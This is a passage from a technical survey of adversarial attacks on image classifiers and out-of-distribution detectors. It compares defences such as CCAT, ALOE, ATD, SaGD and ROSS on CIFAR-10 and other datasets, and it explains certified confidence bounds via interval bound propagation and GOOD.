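Adversarial training gave little protection against distal examples. On MNIST, the thresholds of both adversarially trained networks rounded to 1.00, and the attack still pushed every noise image above them. Adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident in the true class throughout a ball around each training image, but it doesn't constrain confidence elsewhere. A stricter threshold helped in one case. At 95% TPR, the FPR of the SVHN network trained with half clean images fell from 86.3% to 59.3%, while that of the corresponding CIFAR-10 network stayed at 75.0%.

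A classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks had a robust error of only 1.7% but accepted all distal examples. On CIFAR-10, LID rejected 99.9% of distal examples, but its FPR on ordinary adversarial examples was 92.7%, compared with 87.7% for the Mahalanobis detector and 59.9% for CCAT.

The difference probably arises from where the attacks start. A noise image has unusual features from the first layers onwards, and an attack that only maximises the classifier's confidence isn't optimised to make those features look normal. An ordinary adversarial example starts as a real photograph with normal features. The attack may mainly change the features in the last few layers, as in the ResNet-50 measurements described earlier, making them resemble those of another class. A detector that looks for large deviations may then find only small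 ones.

A low distal FPR is therefore no evidence that a system can withstand attacks in general. An attacker who can submit any image will use whatever works, so a classifier that rejects all noise but accepts most perturbed photographs is still easy to attack. A method can do well on both tests, at least on simpler datasets. On SVHN, CCAT had the lowest robust error of all the methods, 39.1%, and a distal FPR of 0.0%. On CIFAR-10, every method with a lower robust error than CCAT accepted more than 70% of distal examples.

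### How comparable the detector results are

The distal figures for the detectors are less reliable than the one for CCAT. CCAT rejects inputs based on confidence, which the attack maximised. Stutz and colleagues used the same attacks on the classifier's output to test the detectors, and none targeted the Mahalanobis or LID score. An adaptive attack would start from noise and search for an image whose features lie close to a class average. The FPR under such an attack could be much higher than 2.4% or 0.1%.

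The detectors also had an advantage in the comparison, because Stutz and colleagues retrained the logistic regression separately for each type of attack, presumably including the distal one. If so, the detectors had learned from examples of attacked noise, whereas CCAT had trained only on photographs and perturbed photographs. The comparison therefore probably understates CCAT's lead on distal examples.

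The detectors also did worse on ordinary adversarial examples in these tests. Lee and colleagues had reported that, at 95% TPR on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector caught 95.8% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and LID caught 82.9%, which correspond to FPRs of 4.2% and 17.1%. Stutz and colleagues used attacks with up to 1,000 steps and several restarts, which raised the FPRs to 87.7% and 92.7%. Their test also required a TPR of 99%, which explains part of the rise, but the original results clearly did not extend to stronger attacks, even ones that ignored the detector.

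### What CCAT's 0.0% covers

Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT's low confidence extends to regions far from the data. The blended digits support this view, but a narrower explanation also fits the distal results. The perturbations in CCAT's training change many pixels by small, irregular amounts, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to images with fine-grained irregularity. Uniform noise is irregular at every pixel, which would make it the easiest kind of seed to reject.

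Two other results also suggest this. When Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on corrupted test images, it rejected all those with Gaussian noise or shot noise, which they attribute to the similarity between such noise and the adversarial examples used in training. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's robust error rose from 68.4% to 92.4% when the attack could change test images by up to 0.06 instead of 0.03. If the predictions were uniform everywhere outside the training balls, the larger radius would not have helped the attacker so much.

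The smoothed noise of Hein and colleagues would help decide between the explanations, because it has soft blobs instead of pixel-level irregularity. If a CCAT network also rejected attacked images of this kind, that would be much stronger evidence that its confidence is low far from the data. On colour images, CCAT's published test is also narrower than ACET's in its radius, which is 0.03 instead of 0.3. However, ACET had trained on the noise used in its test, and CCAT had not. Because the tests differ in these ways, the CIFAR-10 figures of 0.0% for CCAT and 0.8% for ACET do not show which method is better.

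On colour images, the attack on CCAT found no accepted image within 0.03 of the seeds. This result does not show how far, if at all, the region of low confidence extends beyond that distance.

### The cost of rejecting altered images

CCAT's training target does not distinguish a perturbation that hides an object from one that a person would barely notice. When CCAT rejects every photograph with Gaussian noise, the error rate on accepted images falls to 0%, and Stutz and colleagues count this as a success. For a user with a poor camera, these rejections could be a serious fault, since a person can often still recognise the object. The 99% TPR does not include them because it applies only to clean images.

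Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, argue that rejection methods in general reject many weakly perturbed images that a classifier could label correctly. They use CCAT as one of their baselines. Their own system uses a group of networks, each of which outputs a one or a zero to indicate whether the image belongs to a certain set of classes. Each class has its own codeword. If the string of outputs is close enough to a codeword, the system corrects the wrong digits and returns that class. Otherwise it rejects the image. They conclude that this can greatly reduce the number of rejected inputs in some circumstances, and that it suits applications that can tolerate some incorrect labels.

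Correcting errors also makes it easier for noise to get through. Suppose there are n networks and C classes, and the system corrects up to t wrong answers. If the answers to a random noise image behave like independent coin flips, the probability that the system assigns it a class is

C · (number of ways to choose at most t of the n answers) / 2^n.

With 16 networks, ten classes and no correction, the probability that the system accepts random noise is 10/65,536, or 0.015%. If the system corrects up to three wrong answers, there are 697 ways to choose them for each class, and the probability rises to 10.6%. An attacker who searches for noise close to a codeword could succeed considerably more often, and each additional correction increases the number of outputs the system accepts.

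### Classifiers that need evidence for a class

A softmax classifier scores the classes relative to one another, so it can assign 7 a high probability when an image hardly resembles a 7 but resembles the other digits even less. Schott and colleagues address this in their analysis-by-synthesis model for MNIST, which measures how well it can reproduce the input as an example of each class.

The model contains a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. The part that matters when the model classifies an image is the decoder, G_c, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of class c. For an input x, the model looks for the z that gives the best reconstruction and computes a score for the class. Leaving out constants, the score is

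ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ],

where σ is a fixed width. The first term penalises differences between the input and the reconstruction. The second penalises unusual values of z. To find a good z, the model tries 8,000 random values for each class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so it produces more than 80,000 reconstructions for each input.

The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

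p(y | x) = (exp(α·ℓ_y(x)) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α·ℓ_c(x)) + η),

where α is a learned scale and η is a small positive constant. Without η this would be an ordinary softmax, and one very low score could still dominate others that were even lower. The constant η gives every class the same small amount of evidence, so the probabilities become nearly uniform when no class has much evidence of its own.

For example, suppose exp(α·ℓ) is 1 for the class "7" on a typical image of a 7 and close to zero for the other nine digits. With η = 0.0125, the confidence is 1.0125/1.125 = 0.90. Then suppose a noise image has a value of 0.0001 for "7" and 0.00000001 for every other class. An ordinary softmax would give it a confidence of 0.999, because the evidence for "7" is 10,000 times greater than that for any other digit. Adding η lowers the confidence to 0.0126/0.1251, or 0.10.

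The constant works only if evidence is weak far from the data. Schott and colleagues also added it to ordinary networks and found no improvement on unrecognisable images. This is expected, because an ordinary network can produce large logits for noise. If the largest logit is 10, its exponential is about 22,000, and adding 0.0125 makes no practical difference.

In the analysis-by-synthesis model, the squared distance in the score limits the evidence for a class. If x is at least a distance d from every image that the decoder for class c can produce, then ℓ_c(x) is at most −d²/(2σ²). The exponential of this score shrinks rapidly with distance, much as in the radial-basis-function networks described earlier. A perturbation of length r can reduce the distance to no less than d − r, so a small change to noise that starts far from all reconstructions cannot produce strong evidence for any class.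 Schott and colleagues use bounds of this type to show that the predicted label of a clean digit is safe, on average, against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.69. The bounds assume that the search finds the best reconstruction.

Hein and colleagues chose to change the training of ordinary classifiers partly because other researchers had found that generative models can assign high likelihood to inputs from outside their training data. The analysis-by-synthesis model could have this problem if any of its decoders can produce something close to the noise. This seems unlikely for sharp, irregular static, but a decoder might be able to imitate a smooth blob.

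The model's distal test, described in the introduction, covered too few images to be conclusive. Schott and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's structure prevents attackers from computing gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage over networks that they can differentiate. A failed gradient-based search is therefore weak evidence here.

An alternative attack, designed for real digits, repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards its reconstruction as a different digit. A tester could start this attack from a noise image and keep the result within a ball around that image.

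The results for real digits again depend on the type of attack. When the perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 1.5, the analysis-by-synthesis model kept an accuracy of 80%, compared with 35% for the leading adversarially trained network of the time. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the model's accuracy was 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. A version of the model that first converted every pixel to black or white reached 77% under this second attack. Stutz and colleagues later reported that CCAT was more robust than analysis by synthesis on MNIST for three types of perturbation, including these two.

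The larger obstacle is scale. The model needs a separate decoder and search for each class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, and photographs are much harder to reconstruct than digits. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the model classified only 54% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 91% for the standard network of Hein and colleagues. Schott and colleagues suggest that faster and better generative models could narrow this gap.

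## Attacking detectors from real out-of-distribution images

Noise is a convenient starting point for testers, but an attacker often needs a particular picture to be accepted. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, describe an attack that makes an image-moderation service flag harmless uploads as objectionable, which wastes human moderators' time. The attack requires pictures that still look harmless. In another experiment, they printed logos and invented signs that a traffic-sign classifier classified as real traffic signs. It classified the invented signs as the intended traffic sign 95.2% of the time.

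The moderation attack used only queries to a commercial model from the company Clarifai. Sehwag and colleagues started from 30 images of digits, clothing and Gaussian noise, all of which the model rated "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they got every image into each of the four objectionable classes, with a mean confidence of 0.7. ("Safe" is arguably the correct label for a picture of a shoe, so these images are partly ordinary adversarial examples.)

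Uniform noise is also easy to exclude without a classifier. Neighbouring pixel values in such noise differ by 0.33 on average, much more than in most photographs. If an attack changes each value by at most 0.03, it changes each difference by at most 0.06, so the average difference stays at about 0.27 or higher. A filter that rejects every image with an average difference above 0.25 stops all distal adversarial examples that such an attack makes from uniform noise. No rule this simple separates a photograph of a classroom from one of a ship. Training on noise has the same weakness, as ACET's results on CIFAR-100 photographs showed.

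Testers therefore turned to perturbed OOD images, which are real images from outside the classifier's classes, changed slightly to raise the classifier's confidence.

### How the attack depends on the score

Let S(u) be a detector's score for an image u, with higher values for images that look more legitimate. The attacker searches for the perturbation δ that maximises S(u + δ) without changing any pixel value by more than ε. If S is the confidence, this is the same attack as before with a different seed.

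The energy score is log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where z₁ to z_K are the logits. Unlike the confidence, it depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 and an energy score of 2.41. An attack that changes them to 2, −5 and −5 raises the confidence to 0.998 but lowers the energy score to 2.00. This makes the image more likely to pass a confidence threshold and less likely to pass an energy threshold.

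ODIN, a popular detector from 2017, divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and first changes the input slightly to raise the resulting score. At the usual T = 1,000, the score is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_m − z̄) / T),

where z_m is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average. An attack on ordinary confidence usually increases this lead too, but it has little reason to continue once the confidence is close to 1.

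For a feature-distance score such as the Mahalanobis score, the attacker picks a class and moves the image's features towards that class's average. If the detector uses the distance to the nearest training images, the attacker moves the features towards those of one of these images instead.

Some detectors use models such as CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the image and one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies the softmax function. The attacker changes the image to increase its similarity to one of the captions. If the constant is 100 and there are ten classes, a lead of 0.05 over every other caption gives a confidence of 0.94, and a lead of 0.10 gives 0.9996. The attacker can compute the gradient through the image encoder just as through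 an ordinary classifier.

### Raising and lowering scores

An attacker can also lower the score of a legitimate image so that the detector rejects it, which denies service to legitimate users. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) calls this a score-minimising attack, and uses "score-maximising" for attacks that raise the score of an unwanted image so that the detector accepts it.

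Published false-positive rates can combine the effects of attacking legitimate images and attacking OOD images. Suppose that a threshold of τ = 0.80 accepts 95% of clean legitimate images, and that an attack then lowers the confidence on all legitimate images to 0.30. If the tester resets the threshold to restore a 95% TPR, τ falls to 0.30. An unaltered OOD photograph with a confidence of 0.50 then counts as a false positive, although the original threshold would have rejected it. To measure how many unwanted images pass a deployed threshold, a tester has to set τ on clean legitimate images and attack only the OOD images.

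### The first tests on photographs

Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, starting from real out-of-distribution images, with thresholds set for a 95% TPR on clean images. One detector was ODIN on a DenseNet, and the other was a "confidence-calibrated" classifier trained towards uniform probabilities on synthetic images from a generative network. They chose a random target class for each image and ran 100 PGD steps to raise that class's probability. The table gives the FPR.

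| Seed images | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| VOC12 (everyday scenes) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN accepted less than 22% of the images from each source. At ε = 8/255, about the radius of 0.03 that Stutz and colleagues used for noise, it accepted most of the attacked photographs but none of the attacked noise, so a test that used only noise would have missed the problem. The result for noise depends on the network, though. On a Wide ResNet, the FPR for attacked Gaussian noise was close to 100%.

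The calibrated classifier looks more robust, but its FPR hardly rises when the radius doubles. Sehwag and colleagues found that the FPR didn't approach 100% even with no limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker could replace any seed with a photograph that the classifier accepts, so a successful perturbation exists for every seed. The attack often failed to find one, and they suspect that the network's gradients were uninformative. The figures of 42% to 47% are therefore lower bounds, and the true rates could be much higher.

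They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 8/255, the attack moved 22.9% of CIFAR-10 test images into a chosen wrong class, compared with 44.9% of ImageNet images, 54.9% of VOC12 images and 87.9% of Gaussian noise images. These rates were computed without a confidence threshold, so they are not false-positive rates, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that adversarial training constrains a network near its training images and not elsewhere.

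As a remedy, Sehwag and colleagues added a "none of these" class and trained it on attacked OOD images. Training with 5,000 ImageNet images reduced the attack's success rate on other ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%.

### Training on perturbed outliers

The best-known version of this idea is ALOE, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. ALOE combines adversarial training on legitimate images with a perturbed form of Outlier Exposure. It minimises

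Σ_x max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · Σ_u max_δ [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(u + δ)],

where x runs over training images with true class y and u over outliers, which are unrelated images collected for training. The second term is the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the network's output. For each outlier, PGD looks for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from uniform, and training then reduces the loss at that point. ACET does something similar, but it starts from noise, while ALOE takes its outliers from a collection of 80 million small images from the web.

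Chen and colleagues tested DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 against six OOD datasets. Their attack took ten steps with ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, and raised the confidence on OOD images while lowering it on legitimate ones. The table compares five kinds of training, with the largest softmax probability as the score. It gives false-positive rates at 95% TPR, averaged over the six datasets.

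| Training | Legitimate images | Outliers | FPR, clean | FPR, attacked | Test accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | None | 51.7% | 99.98% | 94.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | Clean | Clean | 4.5% | 99.99% | 94.6% |
| Adversarial training | Perturbed | None | 67.0% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| AOE | Perturbed | Clean | 10.5% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| ALOE | Perturbed | Perturbed | 5.5% | 54.0% | 93.9% |

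Outlier Exposure solves most of the problem on clean OOD images but provides no protection when those images are attacked. Perturbing the outliers during training, the only difference between AOE and ALOE, lowers the attacked FPR from 88.9% to 54.0% and also improves the clean FPR. ALOE barely reduces accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell more, from 75.3% to 71.6%, and ALOE helped less, still accepting 92.0% of attacked OOD images.

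The attack also lowered the scores of legitimate images, so the threshold for 95% TPR is lower than it would be on clean images. Outlier Exposure's 99.99% therefore doesn't mean that nearly every perturbed OOD image would pass a threshold in normal use. ALOE's 54.0% under the same attack is probably also higher than the share that would pass.

Combining ALOE with ODIN lowered the FPR under attack further, to 41.6%, but the attack did not account for ODIN's temperature scaling or input perturbation. An attack on the actual ODIN score might remove this advantage.

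The protection also weakens as the radius grows. Without ODIN, ALOE's FPR under attack on CIFAR-10 was 75.9% at ε = 2/255 and 82.5% at ε = 4/255. ALOE did much better on German traffic signs, with 4.0% and 16.1% at the same radii. Traffic signs are standardised and look very different from the OOD photographs in this test, which may make them easier to separate.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training on one set of outliers can help with another. Let the error of a detector be the average of two rates, the share of legitimate images that an allowed perturbation can get rejected and the share of OOD images that one can get accepted. Then

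error on new outliers ≤ lowest error of any available detector on new outliers + error on training outliers + d/2.

Here d measures how differently the two outlier sets rank detectors. If one detector is much better than another on the training outliers but not on the new ones, d is large and the bound is uninformative. The result explains why varied training outliers are useful, but an attacker can choose images that resemble none of them.

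### Published defences under stronger attacks

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues re-attacked several defences at ε = 8/255. Every attack targeted the detector's own score. They measured AUROC on clean images, then with attacks on the OOD images, the legitimate images or both, and averaged it over eight OOD datasets.

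They included detectors built on vision transformers, which at the time performed best on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 transformer that used confidence as its score, the AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.172 when they raised the scores of OOD images. With a Mahalanobis score, it fell from 0.995 to 0.495 under the same attack and to 0.136 when they lowered the scores of legitimate images. When they attacked both kinds of image, the AUROC rounded to 0.000, so almost every attacked OOD image scored above almost every attacked legitimate one. They cite Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) for the general finding that small perturbations can move images across a detector's boundary in either direction.

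Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not report the FPR, but an AUROC of A implies an FPR of at least 1 − A/0.95 at 95% TPR. When the attack raised only the OOD scores, the transformer with the confidence score must therefore have accepted at least 82% of attacked OOD images on average.

Their tests also show that an attack's effect depends heavily on what it targets. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers and extra training tasks to adversarial training, was originally tested against attacks on its classifier. Such an attack on legitimate images lowered its AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.813, while an attack on its detection score lowered it to 0.544.

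Their own defence, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), separates detection from classification. A fixed, adversarially trained network f converts each image into features. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that the features come from a legitimate image. A generator G turns random numbers z into artificial features and learns to fool D. The discriminator maximises the average of

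log min_δ D(f(x + δ)) + α · log(1 − max_δ D(f(u + δ))) + (1 − α) · log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a legitimate image, u is a real outlier and α = 0.5. PGD finds the worst perturbations for both kinds of real image. The generated features need no perturbation because the generator already produces them to deceive D. The real outliers in training were photographs of food.

A more recent defence, SaGD, uses no outliers. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train a network to place images of the same class close together in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic. They perturb the legitimate training images with an attack called Jitter and use an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At test time, SaGD rejects an image if its features are too far from those of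 its k-th nearest training image.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD's FPR at 95% TPR rose only from 22.5% on clean images to 28.7% under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. The same attack raised the FPR from 27.5% to 57.0% for ATD and from 23.6% to 66.1% for ATOM, an older defence that perturbs outliers during training but not legitimate images. Most of SaGD's resistance came from the Jitter training, without which its FPR under PGD was 73.2%. Removing the special optimiser raised the FPR under PGD only to 30.9%, but raised the FPR on clean images to 30.3%.

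The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10. The middle four columns come from Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests at ε = 8/255 and are broadly comparable. Those tests used 100 attack steps against ATOM and ATD but only ten against the other defences, so the table may understate ATD's lead over the first four. The last column gives AUROCs before and after an attack from other tests, so it is not comparable with the rest. Its figure for ALOE comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other three from Li and colleagues.

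| Defence | Clean | OOD scores raised | Legitimate scores lowered | Both | Other tests (not comparable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.442 | 0.462 | 0.174 | – |
| HAT, a gentler variant | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.560 | 0.325 | – |
| OSAD | 0.698 | 0.407 | 0.411 | 0.154 | – |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.983 → 0.913 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.882 → 0.726 |
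| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.693 | 0.942 → 0.796 |
| SaGD | – | – | – | – | 0.958 → 0.947 |

The first four defences use confidence as their score here. OSAD's figures are higher in the previous example because OSAD used OpenMax there instead. ALOE's clean AUROC of 0.843 is well below the 0.983 that Chen and colleagues reported, probably in part because Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it with a radius of 8/255 instead of 1/255. Training against larger perturbations can make a detector worse on ordinary images.

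ATD clearly did best in the four comparable columns, and its clean AUROC was still 0.943. Under the raising attack, its FPR was at least 9%, compared with at least 43% for ALOE and at least 53% for ATOM. On CIFAR-100, ATOM nearly matched ATD against the raising attack (AUROC 0.728 versus 0.739). ATOM's AUROC was only 0.085 when both kinds of image were attacked, mainly because of the attacks on legitimate images, which it was not trained to resist.

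SaGD's results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used five attacks from a standard toolbox. These attacks are designed to change a classifier's label, but SaGD rejects images by distance. Some of the results suggest that the attacks didn't target the detection scores effectively. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's FPR fell from 50.9% on clean images to 48.3% under PGD. An attack on the detection score should never make the detector better, because it could always leave the image unchanged. Under another attack, FAB, ATD's results on CIFAR-100 were the same as on clean images. ATOM's AUROC under PGD was 0.726 in these tests, compared with 0.067 in the earlier tests when the attack targeted both kinds of image.

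SaGD may still be more robust than ATD, but testing this would require minimising the distance between an OOD image's features and those of the training images. Li and colleagues compare many detectors under the same conditions and report that ACET and CCU, two confidence-based defences, had an average FPR of over 60% on CIFAR-10 and over 80% on CIFAR-100.

### Smoothing the score of a trained network

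All of these defences require training, whereas a post-hoc detector works with an existing network. Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, a method for making post-hoc detectors more robust. ROSS adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and computes a base score for each copy. It then takes the median m of these scores and their median absolute deviation σ, the typical distance of a score from the median. ROSS relies on scores varying more around OOD images than around legitimate ones.

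Let s be the threshold on m that accepts 95% of held-out legitimate images. The final score is

S = min(s, m) + max(0, m − s) · (1 + λ/σ),

where λ is a positive constant. Suppose that s = 0.80 and λ = 0.01. An image with m = 0.90 and σ = 0.02 gets a score of 0.80 + 0.10 · 1.5 = 0.95. If σ were 0.001, the score would be 1.90. An image with m = 0.70 gets 0.70, however stable its scores are.

An attacker has to raise the scores of about half the noisy copies to move the median, which is harder than raising a single score. According to Stoica and colleagues, ROSS outperforms earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points and resists both attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it. They contrast it with detectors that perturb each input before scoring it, such as ODIN, which does so to raise the score, and the newer PRO, which does so to lower it. Each defends against one kind of attack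 but remains vulnerable to the other.

Under the formula, an image with m below s keeps its median as its score, and any other image scores at least s. At a threshold of s or lower, including one set for 99% TPR, ROSS therefore accepts exactly the same images as the median alone, whatever the value of σ, so the stability bonus adds no protection. The bonus can still improve the AUROC by reordering images that already pass.

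Smoothing with more noise makes the score more robust but less accurate on clean images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and a 95% TPR, the detector using median-smoothed GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, accepted an average of 53.8% of clean OOD images across six datasets.

The computation resists only gradient-based attacks that ignore the smoothing, although Stoica and colleagues describe it as gradient-free and therefore inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks. The base score still has a gradient at every noisy copy, and an attacker can average these gradients over many copies to find a direction that raises most of the scores. A convincing test of ROSS would include this attack.

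### Whether to accept a perturbed legitimate image

People disagree about whether a detector should reject a slightly perturbed photograph of a dog that the classifier now labels "cat", but everyone agrees that it should reject a perturbed photograph of a classroom if the classifier's only classes are animals and vehicles.

Chen and colleagues argue that the detector should accept a perturbed in-distribution image, because the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows and the image still belongs to one of the classes. They attribute the wrong label to the classifier. Li and colleagues agree, and object that detectors that treat such images as OOD raise many unnecessary alarms. Lee and colleagues, whose Mahalanobis detector appeared earlier, instead counted adversarial examples among the abnormal inputs to be detected.

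Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, also want detectors to catch adversarial images. They perturbed test images to attack classifiers and measured how often 16 post-hoc detectors accepted the perturbed images at 95% TPR. On CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 8/255 made the classifier mislabel nearly every image. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each of five detectors accepted after an attack by PGD or by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

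| Score | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 99.3% | 39.8% |
| Energy | 99.6% | 51.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.0% | 43.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 47.8% | 54.0% |

DeepFool changed every label but was much less successful at getting images past the confidence threshold. This is expected because DeepFool stops near the boundary between two classes, where both have similar probabilities and confidence is low. PGD continues to increase the error after the label changes, so the network often becomes very confident in the wrong class.

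The Mahalanobis detectors did best against PGD, but their success varied widely between attacks, none of which targeted their scores. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.95% under PGD, but 52.9% under a one-step attack and 49.2% under DeepFool, both close to guessing. Lorenz and colleagues propose a series of increasingly demanding tests, ending with adaptive attacks or perturbed OOD images. They don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

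Their figures cannot be compared with the false-positive rates for perturbed OOD images in the earlier tables. A detector that accepted every perturbed photograph of a known class would have an FPR of 100% in their test, but Chen and colleagues would count this as a success.

Lorenz and colleagues accept that a perturbed image of a dog is modified legitimate data rather than data from a different source. They add to the definition that the classifier's attention must differ between the original and the perturbed image. They measure this with Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most influence a prediction. The map describes the network's response, and a second network could produce the same map for both images, so the map can't establish whether the image itself belongs to the training distribution.

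For a system that acts on the classifier's label, it is more useful to ask whether that label is correct. In Chen and colleagues' results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1/255, the confidence threshold accepted 89.3% of perturbed test images, but the network labelled only 25.4% correctly under the same type of attack. If both figures refer to the same attacked images, the system accepted at least 63.9% of them with a wrong label, even though the detector did well by Chen and colleagues' definition.

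Rejecting all perturbed legitimate images isn't ideal either, since the classifier may label some of them correctly. Stutz and colleagues avoid the dispute with their robust test error, which counts only the wrong labels that the system accepts. The FPR is the appropriate measure for perturbed OOD images, as it is for distal adversarial examples. A tester who attacks both legitimate and OOD images should therefore set one threshold on clean legitimate images and report the two results separately.

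## Proving an upper limit on confidence

An attack can fail even though the classifier would accept some allowed version of the image. A certificate proves an upper limit on the classifier's confidence everywhere in a stated region, such as the L∞ ball of radius ε around a seed. If that limit is below the threshold τ, no attack that stays in the region can succeed.

The worst-case FPR is the share of seeds whose ball contains at least one input that the classifier accepts. Suppose the seeds are 100 noise images, an attack succeeds on 3 of them, and certificates rule out success on 90. The worst-case FPR is then between 3% and 10%, because the other 7 images remain undecided.

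### Guaranteed FPR and AUROC

To turn certificates into the usual metrics, a tester replaces the confidence of each OOD input with its proved maximum. Let C(u_j) be this maximum for the j-th of m OOD inputs. Then

guaranteed FPR = (number of u_j with C(u_j) ≥ τ) / m.

The guaranteed AUROC is the probability that a random legitimate input has a higher confidence than the proved maximum for a random OOD input. For the same images, threshold and radius,

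attacked FPR ≤ worst-case FPR ≤ guaranteed FPR,

guaranteed AUROC ≤ worst-case AUROC ≤ attacked AUROC.

Without a useful certificate, the only safe upper limit on confidence is 100%, which gives a guaranteed FPR of 100% and a guaranteed AUROC of 0%. Even a strong classifier can get these figures if nobody has proved that it is strong.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. For pixel i of a seed x, the limits are l_i = max(0, x_i − ε) and u_i = min(1, x_i + ε). A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant b. The sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every pixel with a negative weight is at its lower limit, so

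upper limit = Σ max(w_i, 0) · u_i + Σ min(w_i, 0) · l_i + b,

lower limit = Σ max(w_i, 0) · l_i + Σ min(w_i, 0) · u_i + b.

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives valid limits for the unit's output. These output limits become the l_i and u_i of the next layer.

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so the last step bounds those differences directly. Let h be the outputs of the last hidden layer and W_k the weights for class k. The difference

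z_k − z_j = (W_k − W_j) · h + b_k − b_j

is itself a weighted sum, and the rule above gives an upper limit for it, D_kj. Bounding the two logits separately would give a looser result, because the same hidden unit could then take one value in z_k and another in z_j.

The probability of class k is 1 / Σ_j exp(−(z_k − z_j)), which increases with each difference. The confidence anywhere in the ball is therefore at most

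max_k 1 / Σ_j exp(−D_kj), with D_kk = 0.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and two pixels. The first logit exceeds the second by 0.2 at the seed, and this difference is linear in the pixels, with weights 1 and −2. With ε = 0.1, the difference can rise by at most 0.1 · (1 + 2) = 0.3, to 0.5. The probability of the first class is then at most 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62. The second class can lead by at most 0.1, which gives it a probability of at most 0.52, so the confidence limit is 0.62. A threshold of 0.7 therefore provably rejects every input in the ball.

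In this example the limit is exact, because an attack can reach it by raising the first pixel and lowering the second. With more layers, the limit is usually too high. Suppose two hidden units both output the value of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it does not record that the two units always have the same value.

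Later layers amplify such errors. A weighted sum with 100 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1 makes the intervals about ten times wider, so five such layers make them about 100,000 times wider, unless ReLU sets many of them to zero. For an ordinary image classifier, the upper limit on confidence is therefore practically 100%.

### GOOD: training for a low limit

GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), the method that Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes IBP useful by training the network to have low limits. For an outlier image u, let a(u) be the largest D_kj over all pairs of classes. Training minimises

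average of −log p_y(x) over legitimate images + κ · average of log(a(u)² / 2 + 1) over outliers,

where κ is a weight. If a(u) is zero, the logits are equal throughout the ball and every class has the same probability. The logarithm is needed because a(u) can be enormous early in training. A value of 1,000 adds a loss of only 13.1, so it does not overwhelm the classification loss. To keep training stable, Bitterwolf and colleagues also increase ε and κ gradually.

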